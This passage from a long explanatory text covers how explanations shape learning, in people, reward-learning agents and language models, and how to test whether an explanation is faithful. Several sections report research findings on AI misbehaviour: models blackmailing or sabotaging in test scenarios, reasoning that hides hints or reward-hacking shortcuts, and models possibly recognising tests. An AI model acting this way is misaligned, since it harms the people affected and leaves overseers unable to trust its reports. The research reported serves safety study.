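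In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) proposed another reason for the effect. If explaining something means placing it under a general pattern, people who try to explain should look for patterns and favour the ones that cover the most cases. To test this, they showed 150 people pictures of eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three glorps had square bodies and three drents had round ones. A less obvious rule covered all eight. The glorps had pointy feet and the drents had flat feet, though no two robots had feet of the same shape. Half the participants wrote down why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half described each robot.

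Of the 75 people who explained, 26 found the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 who described. Forty of the describers instead gave body shape as the difference, compared with 14 of the explainers. The describers had mentioned feet more often, so paying attention to feet was not enough to find the rule. They tended to name particular shapes, such as a triangle, whereas explainers were more likely to use general terms such as "pointy". The describers did, however, better remember the individual robots that fitted the pattern of body shapes.

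Even if the request to explain hinted that there was a rule to find, that hint can't account for the whole effect. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo told all 240 participants that they would later have to sort new robots. Of the 120 who explained, 48 found the rule about feet, compared with 16 of the 120 who only thought aloud.

### When explaining gets in the way

People who look for broad patterns are at a disadvantage when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour and a feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation. For half the participants, climate separated the two categories perfectly. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern, and a different pair could break it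 in each round, so the only way to get every vehicle right was to remember the colours.

Participants continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly or completed 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned more about the climate features and less about the colours. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

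A second experiment gave a similar result with people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining led to more errors when the patterns of age and personality had exceptions, and made no detectable difference when they had none. Here the comparison group expected to explain later, so both groups had the same reason to think explanations existed.

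A trainer can expect the same risk with an agent, although none of these experiments involved an agent. If the robot is supposed to go round pallets but stop for people, an explanation that mentions only obstacles may teach it to go round people too.

### An early counterpart in AI

Computer scientists had already built programs that learn by explaining. Williams and Lombrozo mention explanation-based learning, a line of research whose standard references are two papers from 1986, one by Gerald DeJong and Raymond Mooney and one by Tom Mitchell and two colleagues. The program starts with a theory of its subject, written as logical rules. When it meets an example, it works in three steps:

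1. It uses the theory to prove that the example belongs to a category.
2. It discards every feature of the example that the proof did not use.
3. It keeps what remains as a general rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with the rule that it needs a gap of at least 0.9 metres. It could then conclude from a single pallet that leaves a 0.8-metre gap that any obstacle leaving less than 0.9 metres requires another route. The robot would leave the pallet's colour and the weekday out of this conclusion because the proof doesn't depend on them.

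The method learns a great deal from one example because the theory already contains most of the knowledge it needs. But somebody has to write the theory, and any mistake in it carries over into what the program learns. An agent that learns from a camera image and a reward usually has no such theory, so its trainer has to supply the explanations.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving explanations to agents that learn from rewards helps them. They took the idea partly from Lombrozo's 2006 review and her work with Carey on Explanation for Export.

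The agents entered a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. The target might be the only green object in one episode and the only large one in another. The other features came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so an agent that had seen only three objects could mistake any of them for the odd one out. The room had a flat version, seen from above, and a three-dimensional version, in which the agent could not see everything at once and had to remember what it had passed.

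A program supplied two kinds of explanation during training. Property explanations appeared when the agent came close to an object. They listed the object's features, for example that it was a red, horizontally striped triangle in the corner. Reward explanations appeared after the agent chose an object. A correct choice might produce "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped", while a wrong choice produced a list of the features that the chosen object shared with others.

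The agent did not read these explanations. It had to predict them, as an extra task alongside choosing its actions. Training reduced the sum of two losses, which are measures of error:

total loss = reward-learning loss + *w* × explanation loss

explanation loss = sum over the words of −log(probability the agent gave to the correct word)

The correct word adds about 0.69 to the explanation loss if the agent gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the agent gives it a probability of 0.99. The weight *w* was 0.033 in the main tasks, which kept the two losses at a similar size early in training.

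The extra task helps because the agent predicts words and chooses actions from the same memory. To predict "uniquely horizontal-striped", the agent has to keep information about the textures of all four objects in memory, and it can then use this information to choose an object. Nothing in the training requires the agent to act on its predictions. Because it never takes explanations as input, it doesn't need them after training.

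Agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91% of the time in the flat room and 93% of the time in the three-dimensional one. Agents that learned from reward alone scored 62% and 30%, compared with 25% for random choice. In the flat room, the reward-only agents learned to find objects in an unusual position and, less reliably, objects with an unusual colour, but they learned almost nothing about shape and texture.

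Explanations were most useful when the relevant feature was hard to pick up. In an easier version of the flat task, where only position or colour ever mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations as with them.

### Features that always go together

In the next experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to choose a target that was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had the unusual colour, another the unusual shape and a third the unusual texture. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to follow.

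Some agents learned without explanations. Others predicted explanations that mentioned only one of the three features, though the rewards were the same for every agent.

| Feature | Agents without explanations that followed it | Agents that followed it when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55% | 96% |
| Shape | 24% | 88% |
| Texture | 15% | 86% |

*Figures are average shares of test choices.*

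This is the closest parallel to Rehder's ants. A stated cause replaced the agent's own preference for colour and determined how it treated new cases. The warehouse robot is often in the same position, because obstacles in a real building regularly coincide with many other things, such as a particular time of day.

All three features predicted the reward equally well, so explanations that mentioned texture were as accurate as those that mentioned colour. The agents followed whichever feature the program's explanations mentioned. This should also worry trainers, because if they name a feature that merely accompanied the real cause, the agent will probably learn it just as thoroughly. An agent might more easily disregard explanations that conflicted with the rewards, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test these.

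### Learning to experiment

An agent that can act can also discover causes itself. In the most ambitious task, each episode had four trials, and one feature, such as shape, mattered in all of them. The agent could not see which feature mattered, and the feature changed between episodes.

In the first three trials, no object was unique. The agent had a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial. If it gave one object a different shape and then earned a reward for choosing it, it could infer that shape mattered. The fourth trial had no wand, and a different object was unique in each feature. The agent earned 1 point for a correct choice in an early trial and 10 in the last, so it had good reason to spend the early trials experimenting.

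All four objects started out alike on the easy levels, but on the hard levels their features came in pairs. For example, if there were two squares and two triangles, the agent had to turn one square into a triangle and then choose the remaining square, which was now unique.

Agents that predicted explanations succeeded 97% of the time on the easy levels and 91% on the hard ones. Agents trained without them stayed at about 24% on both. For this task the reward explanations also named the feature that mattered in the current episode, so the agents had practised predicting the fact they needed to discover. In the test they saw no explanations, so they still had to discover it by experiment.

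### Explanations or extra labels

Any additional task might improve an agent's learning, whether or not it involves explanations. Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls to examine this.

| What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|
| Random explanations that had nothing to do with the room | No benefit in any task |
| Explanations true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing | Slower learning on the basic task, none on the experiments |
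| Explanations as input rather than as something to predict | No benefit |
| Explanations both as input and as something to predict | Worse than prediction alone |
| Practice at choosing objects by a named property, such as "red" | No clear benefit |
| The task of reconstructing the whole image | Not enough without explanations, and not needed with them |

Predicting random explanations didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from predicting just any structured text. Reconstructing the image gives an agent far more information than a sentence does, so the amount of information can't explain the benefit either. When explanations were both input and target, the agent could presumably copy them without learning anything about the objects.

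None of these controls gave the agent the same facts in another form. For the warehouse robot, a trainer could replace "because something was blocking the short aisle" with the code 1, and "because the navigation had failed" with the code 2. If the robot learned equally well by predicting the codes, the benefit would come from labels that identify the relevant feature, and those labels would not need to be in words. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions without language could probably serve the same purpose. They also mention earlier work in which a program learned a reasoning task better when it had to predict an abstract label for the task's structure.

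Their definition of an explanation also includes statements like "This is a red striped triangle", which would normally count as a description, since it doesn't answer a why-question. In the three-dimensional room, these property explanations alone were about as useful as property and reward explanations together. Only the hard experiments required reward explanations for agents to learn anything. The case that explaining why adds something to description therefore depends mostly on one task.

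Each condition had only two to five training runs. The gaps of 30 to 70 percentage points in the main results are far larger than the variation between runs, so the small number of runs matters little there. The comparison of property and reward explanations is less certain, because the agents that had only one kind of explanation were trained just twice.

The biggest obstacle to using the method elsewhere is the source of the explanations. The program that wrote them had also built the room, so its explanations were always correct and came at the right moment. A human trainer is slower and sometimes wrong. The agents also needed many repetitions because they had to learn the words along with the task, whereas a person can learn from a single explanation. Lampinen and colleagues cite a less successful attempt by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, who found no improvement when language-processing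 models had to predict explanations, though giving models relevant explanations as input did help in some cases.

### Giving language models reasons

Language models can already interpret ordinary prose, so their trainers can write explanations in it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training. The earlier version was a list of principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. This approach makes sense if a model that has learned the reason for a principle will also behave well in unforeseen situations.

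Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional test scenarios in which an AI agent could advance its goal by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

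| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values and ethics | About 3% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same kind of conversations, without a final revision of the replies | 19% |

Training on good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. To get replies that included reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model an extra instruction as it wrote them, such as to think carefully about its role and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the new copy of the model learned to give such reasons without it.

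The conversations about dilemmas are more impressive because they look so different from the test, where the model has to act. In the conversations, a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They also total only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for a set of scenarios that achieved a similar result.

The replies in these comparisons differed in more than whether they gave reasons. The added instruction called for openness and deference to people as well as careful thought, so the replies may also have shown better conduct. In one example, the model explains why it won't falsify a performance record and plans to raise its objection through the proper channels. The final revision of the advice likewise brought each reply closer to the constitution in every respect. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone,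 and that the two together seem to work best. Their results support this conclusion but do not show how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, some of which described a character's reasons for acting. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of tests. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

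*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on about 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI chooses a good action, including its reasons for avoiding the alternative. A second copy learned from documents in which the AI chooses badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

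On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two that had read documents did about equally well, and on some tests much better than the third. On one test of whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent without teaching the choices they described. The documents might also have helped the copies recognise tests, which would raise their scores without improving their conduct.

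The two sets of results are compatible because OpenAI used one existing collection of documents and left out safety training, while Anthropic wrote its own material and combined it with other methods. But OpenAI's results show that a model can be trained on a very large number of reasons and behave no differently as an agent.

Neither company's experiments compared training on reasons with training on rules. Suppose the warehouse forbids waiting in aisles so that people can get out quickly in a fire. A robot that has learned only the rule may wait in front of a fire door, because a doorway isn't an aisle. A robot that has learned the reason should keep the door clear, but may decide that it can wait in a dead-end aisle, which breaks the rule. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same rules, add the reasons for one and an equal amount of other text for the other, and then test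 both on cases like the fire door and the dead-end aisle.

A related method trains a model to follow the principles it states. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a language model writes rules that describe how it handles certain requests, and training rewards agreement between the rules and its responses. Training used 756 examples from eight of ten categories, and agreement also improved in the two left out. However, the method can adjust the rules as well as the responses, so a model could reach agreement by stating a worse principle, and someone still has to judge whether the principle is good.

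### Writing explanations for training

The research suggests the following steps for a trainer. They draw on findings about students, small simulated agents and language models, and nobody has tested them together.

1. Find out what made the action right before writing anything. Rerun the trip in simulation without the pallet, then without anything else that might have mattered. An agent may adopt whatever feature the explanation names, so a wrong explanation can be worse than none.
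2. Describe the cause in terms that will fit the next case. "Something was blocking the short aisle" applies to a forklift, but "there was a pallet" does not.
3. Respond to what the agent has just done, including its mistakes. If the robot went back to the depot, the explanation should be that this was wrong because the long aisle was clear.
4. State the exceptions. If the robot must stop for people, the explanation for going round a pallet should mention that this applies only to objects.
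5. Make the agent produce the explanation. An agent that learns by reward can predict it as an extra output, and a language model can learn from replies that contain the reasons.
6. Use varied cases, and keep some back for testing. Kutasov and colleagues found that even adding tools the model had no use for made its safety training carry over better to the test scenarios.

The second and fourth steps can conflict, because a broad explanation is more likely to have exceptions. The trainer can list the exceptions if there are only a few, but if there are many, the pattern may be the wrong one to teach, and the robot might do better to learn the cases individually. People likewise did best with the misleading vehicles by remembering their colours.

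### Signs of the wrong lesson

Suppose that during training, staff put an orange cone next to every pallet that blocked the short aisle. The robot could then earn full reward by avoiding blocked aisles or by avoiding cones. Its developers can find out which it learned by separating the cones from the blocked aisles, as Lampinen and colleagues separated colour, shape and texture.

| Test | If it learned to avoid blocked aisles | If it learned to avoid cones |
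|---|---|---|
| Pallet without a cone | Takes the long aisle | Drives up to the pallet |
| Cone next to a clear aisle | Takes the short aisle | Takes the long aisle |

The developers need both tests, because a robot that avoids both pallets and cones would pass the first and fail the second. They should also test a robot trained with the same rewards but no explanations. If that robot also follows the cone, the explanations failed to correct an existing preference. If it doesn't, the explanations probably caused the mistake, perhaps because a trainer wrote "because of the cone".

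A robot's average performance can improve even if it has learned the wrong lesson. If it gets better at handling ordinary pallets but worse at stopping for people, it has probably applied a pattern to cases that are exceptions, as the people who explained the vehicles did. Correct explanations do not rule this out. Lampinen and colleagues found that their agents became good at predicting explanations well before they mastered the task, so a robot might explain a blocked aisle correctly while still steering by the cone. Another useful check is to train a copy of the robot on shuffled explanations. If the copy improves just as much, the content of the explanations did not cause the improvement.

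In language models, improvement only on tests that resemble the training data is a warning sign. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training placed more weight on reasons and principles.

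Training can also change behaviour that the explanations never mentioned. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then gave each copy scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and measured how its support for all 66 had changed. If a model supported honesty in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and a share *b* afterwards, its score for honesty was:

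- (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if support rose or stayed the same
- (*b* − *a*) / *a* if it fell

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much training on one would change the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Liu and colleagues predicted the changes better by comparing patterns of activity inside the model as it gave replies that supported or opposed each value. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

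A trainer can't tell from the wording of an explanation what else training on it will change. If a company trains its office assistant on the reasons for keeping clients' files confidential, it should check that the assistant no longer sends files to the wrong people. It should also check whether the assistant still sends clients their own files and admits its mistakes.

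## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

Before the warehouse robot's makers let it give an explanation, they should ask whether the explanation matches what produced the behaviour, whether it helps people predict or correct the robot, and whether people like it. To test the first, which is called faithfulness, they have to experiment on the robot. To test the second, they have to give people a task in which the explanation could help. A short rating form can test only the third, though the makers may be tempted to use it for all three because it is easy.

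An explanation can satisfy the person who hears it and still be false. Suppose the long aisle has a charging point, and the robot takes that aisle whenever its battery falls below 30%. The battery is at 20%, and a pallet stands at the side of the short aisle, with enough room to pass. The robot reports that it took the long aisle because of the pallet. The supervisor can see the pallet, so she accepts the explanation. But it is false, and if she moves the pallet, the robot will still make the same detour the next time its battery is low.

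The false explanation might help her predict the robot for a while. If staff tend to leave pallets there late in the day, when the battery is usually low, she will expect detours at roughly the right times. She will make mistakes when the staff change their habits, and she will never learn that charging the robot at lunchtime would prevent the detours.

### The appeal of a single cause

People like explanations partly for reasons unrelated to their truth. For example, they readily believe a purpose that fits an agent's behaviour, whether or not it is the agent's real purpose. They also prefer explanations that cite few causes, and psychologists have measured how far this preference departs from the evidence.

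In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Among students who did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

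In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two diseases are independent, the probability of having both is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 0.67, compared with 50/750, or about 0.07, for the single disease. The pair was therefore about ten times as likely, but 39% of students chose the single disease.

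Lombrozo estimated that students as a group behaved as if the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other before they considered the frequencies. The table compares some of her results with the choices we would expect with and without this initial preference, assuming the share of students choosing an explanation matched its probability.

| Odds of one disease to two | Expected share choosing one disease, no head start | Expected share, fourfold head start | Actual share |
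|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Each row represents only 18 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a third experiment gave similar results. In that experiment, 108 students watched screens of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading numbers. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely as the one-disease explanation, 41% chose the one-disease explanation.

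The third experiment also showed an effect on memory. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two estimated 8%. A supervisor who settles on a simple explanation of the robot's faults may likewise remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

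Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested whether people judge an explanation's simplicity by counting all its causes or only those it leaves unexplained. In one version of their story, two diseases together cause an alien's symptoms. The alien either caught both independently or has a third disease that caused them. The explanation with the third disease has more causes but only one that is unexplained, and 83% of participants chose it. In another version, a single disease causes the symptoms, and a further disease may or may not have caused that one. Adding the further disease still leaves one unexplained cause, and only 44% of participants added it. These results fit the idea that people count unexplained causes, though only 36 people took part.

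In a larger experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo gave participants a sample of 120 aliens. In one condition, 36 aliens had caught the two diseases independently, and the third disease had caused both in another 18. If choices had matched these frequencies, 33% of participants would have chosen the explanation with the third disease, but 69% did. In a further experiment with 168 people, those who chose this explanation when the evidence did not favour it misremembered the evidence more if they had explained the symptoms before recalling it. So choosing an explanation seems to cause some of the distortion. Pacer and Lombrozo excluded roughly half of the people they recruited for failing questions about the story, so the results come from unusually careful readers.

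Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a cause at the root of several others is worth knowing because it helps people predict its effects and gives them one place to intervene. This idea extends Explanation for Export. It implies that people should care more about a root cause when it reliably produces its effects. In their last experiment, the preference for the root cause did grow as the third disease became a stronger cause of the other two.

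### When simplicity is a reasonable guide

A preference for simple explanations is often sensible. If three diseases occur independently and each affects 10% of aliens, an alien has only a 1% chance of having any particular pair. Complicated theories are also more likely to fit chance patterns in the data, so they may predict new cases less well. The students in the Zorg study went wrong because they kept some of this preference after learning frequencies that should have outweighed it.

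People also rely on simplicity less when the probabilities are clear. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, an explanation with two diseases was one and a half times as likely as an explanation with one. When students also learned how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the most likely explanation rather than the most satisfying one was less effective, as 46% still chose the single disease when they didn't have the figures for pairs. A designer who wants people to weigh two explanations properly should give them the probability of each whole explanation, rather than leave them to multiply the probabilities of its parts.

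*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint, reports two studies with 766 people in which the researchers asked some participants to be accurate and others to be efficient. Participants relied on simplicity more when they were trying to be accurate, and those who used it made slower but more accurate judgements. This is evidence against the view that people use simplicity mainly to save effort.

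But this defence concerns judgements of probability, and people can find a simple explanation satisfying for other reasons. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 adults to rate one-disease and two-disease explanations on 100-point scales, either for probability or for how satisfying they were. Participants then estimated how common the diseases were and how likely the symptoms were under each explanation. The simpler explanation scored 36 points higher on average, and still scored 27 points higher after adjustment for these estimates. In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave participants the probabilities. Simplicity then affected probability ratings less, but its effect on satisfaction ratings was largely unchanged. People may therefore rate an explanation as highly satisfying because it is simple, even when they have all the evidence they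 need.

Newer preprints raise doubts about whether the number of causes explains the preference for simpler explanations. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the preference disappeared when the experimenters described the complex explanation more accessibly, or after participants had seen several similar scenarios. The number of causes stayed the same, so people may have been responding to how easy the explanation was to process. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two separate effects, and it reversed under another causal structure.

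Labels can also mislead people. In experiments with 1,312 people, *The Allure of Simplicity* found that merely calling an explanation the "simplest" could bias people toward it more than the probabilities justified. The label had less effect when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. An agent should not call its explanation the simplest, especially when the user knows little about how the agent works.

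The argument for preferring simple explanations applies to people who have to guess. The warehouse robot has a log and can rerun the trip, so it has little need to guess about its own decision. Suppose it was late and scraped a shelf. A low battery could explain both, but if the reruns show that a pallet delayed it and a dirty lens led to the scrape, the robot should report both causes, even if the supervisor would prefer a single cause.

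### Effects that nobody has checked

Explanations can also differ in latent scope, which is the set of effects an explanation predicts that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) told participants about spells that cause symptoms. Delimenta causes lumps and spots, and Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps.

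Thirty people typed the explanation they found most satisfying for problems of this kind. They gave the narrower spell, which had fewer unverified effects, 72% of the time and the broader one 7% of the time. In another experiment, participants learned that both spells were equally common and always produced their symptoms. When they had to choose the more likely spell, they chose the narrower one 80% of the time.

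Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake:

P(Delimenta | lumps) / P(Homorula | lumps) = [P(Delimenta) / P(Homorula)] × [P(lumps | Delimenta) / P(lumps | Homorula)]

The first ratio on the right is 1 because the spells are equally common, and the second is 1 because both always cause lumps. So the two spells are equally likely. The possible bumps make no difference until someone looks for them.

In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) questioned how strong this preference is. In six experiments with 2,200 people, it was weak at best when participants could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and only a minority reasoned fallaciously. Some of the others may have reasoned sensibly that if bumps would be easy to see and nobody has mentioned any, Daryl probably has none. Stephan found a stronger preference when the missing evidence would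 have been easy to notice.

Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues replied in *The latent scope bias* (2024) with a review of 44 studies, most of which found the preference, and two new studies in which people could write their own answers. The narrower explanation received 55% of answers when the question asked for the most satisfying explanation and 62% when it asked for the most likely, while about a third of answers were noncommittal. These studies are a good response to the complaint about forced choices. The bias appears to be real, but its size depends on the form of the question, so a designer who asks users to compare explanations should let them answer "equally likely".

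The preference could matter when an engineer looks for a fault. Suppose the robot reported an obstacle in the short aisle, but the aisle is now empty. Someone may have left a pallet there and since removed it, or the scanner may have a dirty lens. A dirty lens would also have caused false readings in the packing hall, but nobody has checked for them. If the two causes are equally common, the engineer has no reason yet to favour the pallet, but she will probably find it the better explanation. She should check the packing hall readings to find out which explanation is right.

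### Feeling that one understands

A designer might ask people whether they understand the robot instead of whether they like its explanation. Those answers are unreliable too, because of the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
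2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated it more for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. This difference shows that the drop was more than a general loss of confidence after a hard test.

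One possible source is the question itself. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?" without wanting to hear about radio waves. Similarly, a supervisor who knows which button sends the robot to the depot may say she understands how the robot works.

The illusion extends to explanations of AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues gave non-technical users explanations of a program's individual predictions, in studies with 40 and 107 people. Users' sense that they understood the program as a whole fell once the researchers examined their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from AI could make such illusions more common, because people may think they know whatever they can quickly look up.

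Steyvers and colleagues found a related mismatch between confidence and accuracy in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People read a language model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Conversely, in the StarCraft II study, people who received causal explanations predicted the agent better but did not reliably report understanding it better.

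### Testing faithfulness

Developers cannot tell from any of these ratings whether an explanation is faithful, but they can test it by rerunning the decision with the cited factor altered. If the behaviour stays the same, the stated reason is doubtful. Then they restore that factor, alter one that the explanation left out, and check that the behaviour does not change. The robot that blamed the pallet had a low battery, and its explanation fails both tests. The robot still takes the long aisle when the pallet is gone, and it takes the short one when the pallet is there but the battery is full.

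The second test needs care because every short explanation leaves out real causes. Developers should count only changes that would produce the foil. For example, when a pallet completely blocks the short aisle, the robot can explain why it didn't go that way without mentioning the site rule, because suspending the rule would not send it down that aisle.

They should also exclude steps between the cited cause and the action, such as the scanner's reading of the pallet. If a forklift also blocks the aisle, they have to remove both obstacles for the first test to work.

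An agent built on a language model can act differently each time it gets the same request, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the office assistant attaches a file to an email and says it chose that file because it was the newest. The developers repeat the request 100 times under each of three conditions, with these invented results.

| Condition | Times the assistant attached the original file |
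|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 94 |
| Another file made the newest | 90 |
| Original file moved from the top of the list to the bottom | 11 |

Changing the date made a difference of 4 runs in 100, which could easily be chance. Moving the file made a difference of 83. The assistant was choosing whatever came first in the list, so its stated reason was unfaithful, even though the file was the newest. The company would not have noticed the problem until someone sorted the folder by name.

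*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison to test language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

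Even if all explanations are selective, a contrastive explanation should cite the hint, because the hint was the only difference between the two versions of the question and so caused the difference between the model's answer and the one it would otherwise have given. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages don't describe current models.

Training can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on almost every question, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

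*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a related effect. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

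The robot's makers could run into the same problem if they train it to produce explanations that users rate highly, because this rewards explanations that please people, whether or not the robot acted for those reasons. Nobody has tested this on a warehouse robot, but people's preferences for simple and narrow explanations suggest that it might learn to give those. It would be safer to use ratings only to choose between wordings that have already passed the faithfulness tests.

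### A protocol for the robot

The makers can combine these tests in the following order.

1. Rerun past trips in simulation, altering first the cited cause and then others that might have produced the foil. Reject any explanation that fails.
2. Prepare new trips for people to predict. Include ordinary trips, obstacles that the explanation doesn't name, and cases where the robot fails to reach its goal.
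3. Assign people at random to receive no explanation, the proposed explanation, or a vague one that sounds good.
4. Ask everyone to predict what the robot will do on each new trip and how sure they are. Allow "I don't know".
5. Ask which change would make the robot use the short aisle again.
6. Collect ratings of satisfaction last, so that people don't commit themselves to an opinion before they make predictions.

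The vague explanation is a control, because people might try harder or feel more confident after reading any explanation. If the proposed explanation helps no more than the vague one, the benefit did not come from its content.

Suppose the robot takes the long aisle when anything blocks the short one, and returns to the depot when both are blocked. The makers recruit 180 warehouse workers and split them equally among the three groups. The vague explanation is "The robot takes the best route to deliver on time." The proposed one is "Something was blocking the short aisle, so the robot took the long one to deliver on time. If both are blocked, it goes back to the depot." Each worker predicts what the robot will do on 20 new trips. All the figures below are invented.

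| | No explanation | Vague explanation | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 8 trips with a clear aisle or a pallet | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Correct on 6 trips with other obstacles | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Correct on 6 trips with both aisles blocked | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Correct on all 20 trips | 53% | 53% | 84% |
| Chose the change that would restore the short route | 40% | 42% | 85% |
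| Satisfaction with what they know about the robot, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The vague explanation raises satisfaction by 2.5 points but leaves overall accuracy at 53%. Its ratings are slightly higher than the proposed explanation's, so the makers would have chosen it if they had collected only ratings.

Before they conclude that it doesn't help, they should rule out some less interesting reasons for the result. People might already have been predicting so well that they had no room to improve, but the group with no explanation got almost half the trips wrong. The trips might have been a poor test of understanding, but the proposed explanation raised accuracy by 31 points on the same trips. The study might also have been too small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups of 60 is

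1.98 × 12 × √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 4.3 points

The study can't rule out an improvement of up to about 4 points from the vague explanation, but it does rule out anything close to 31.

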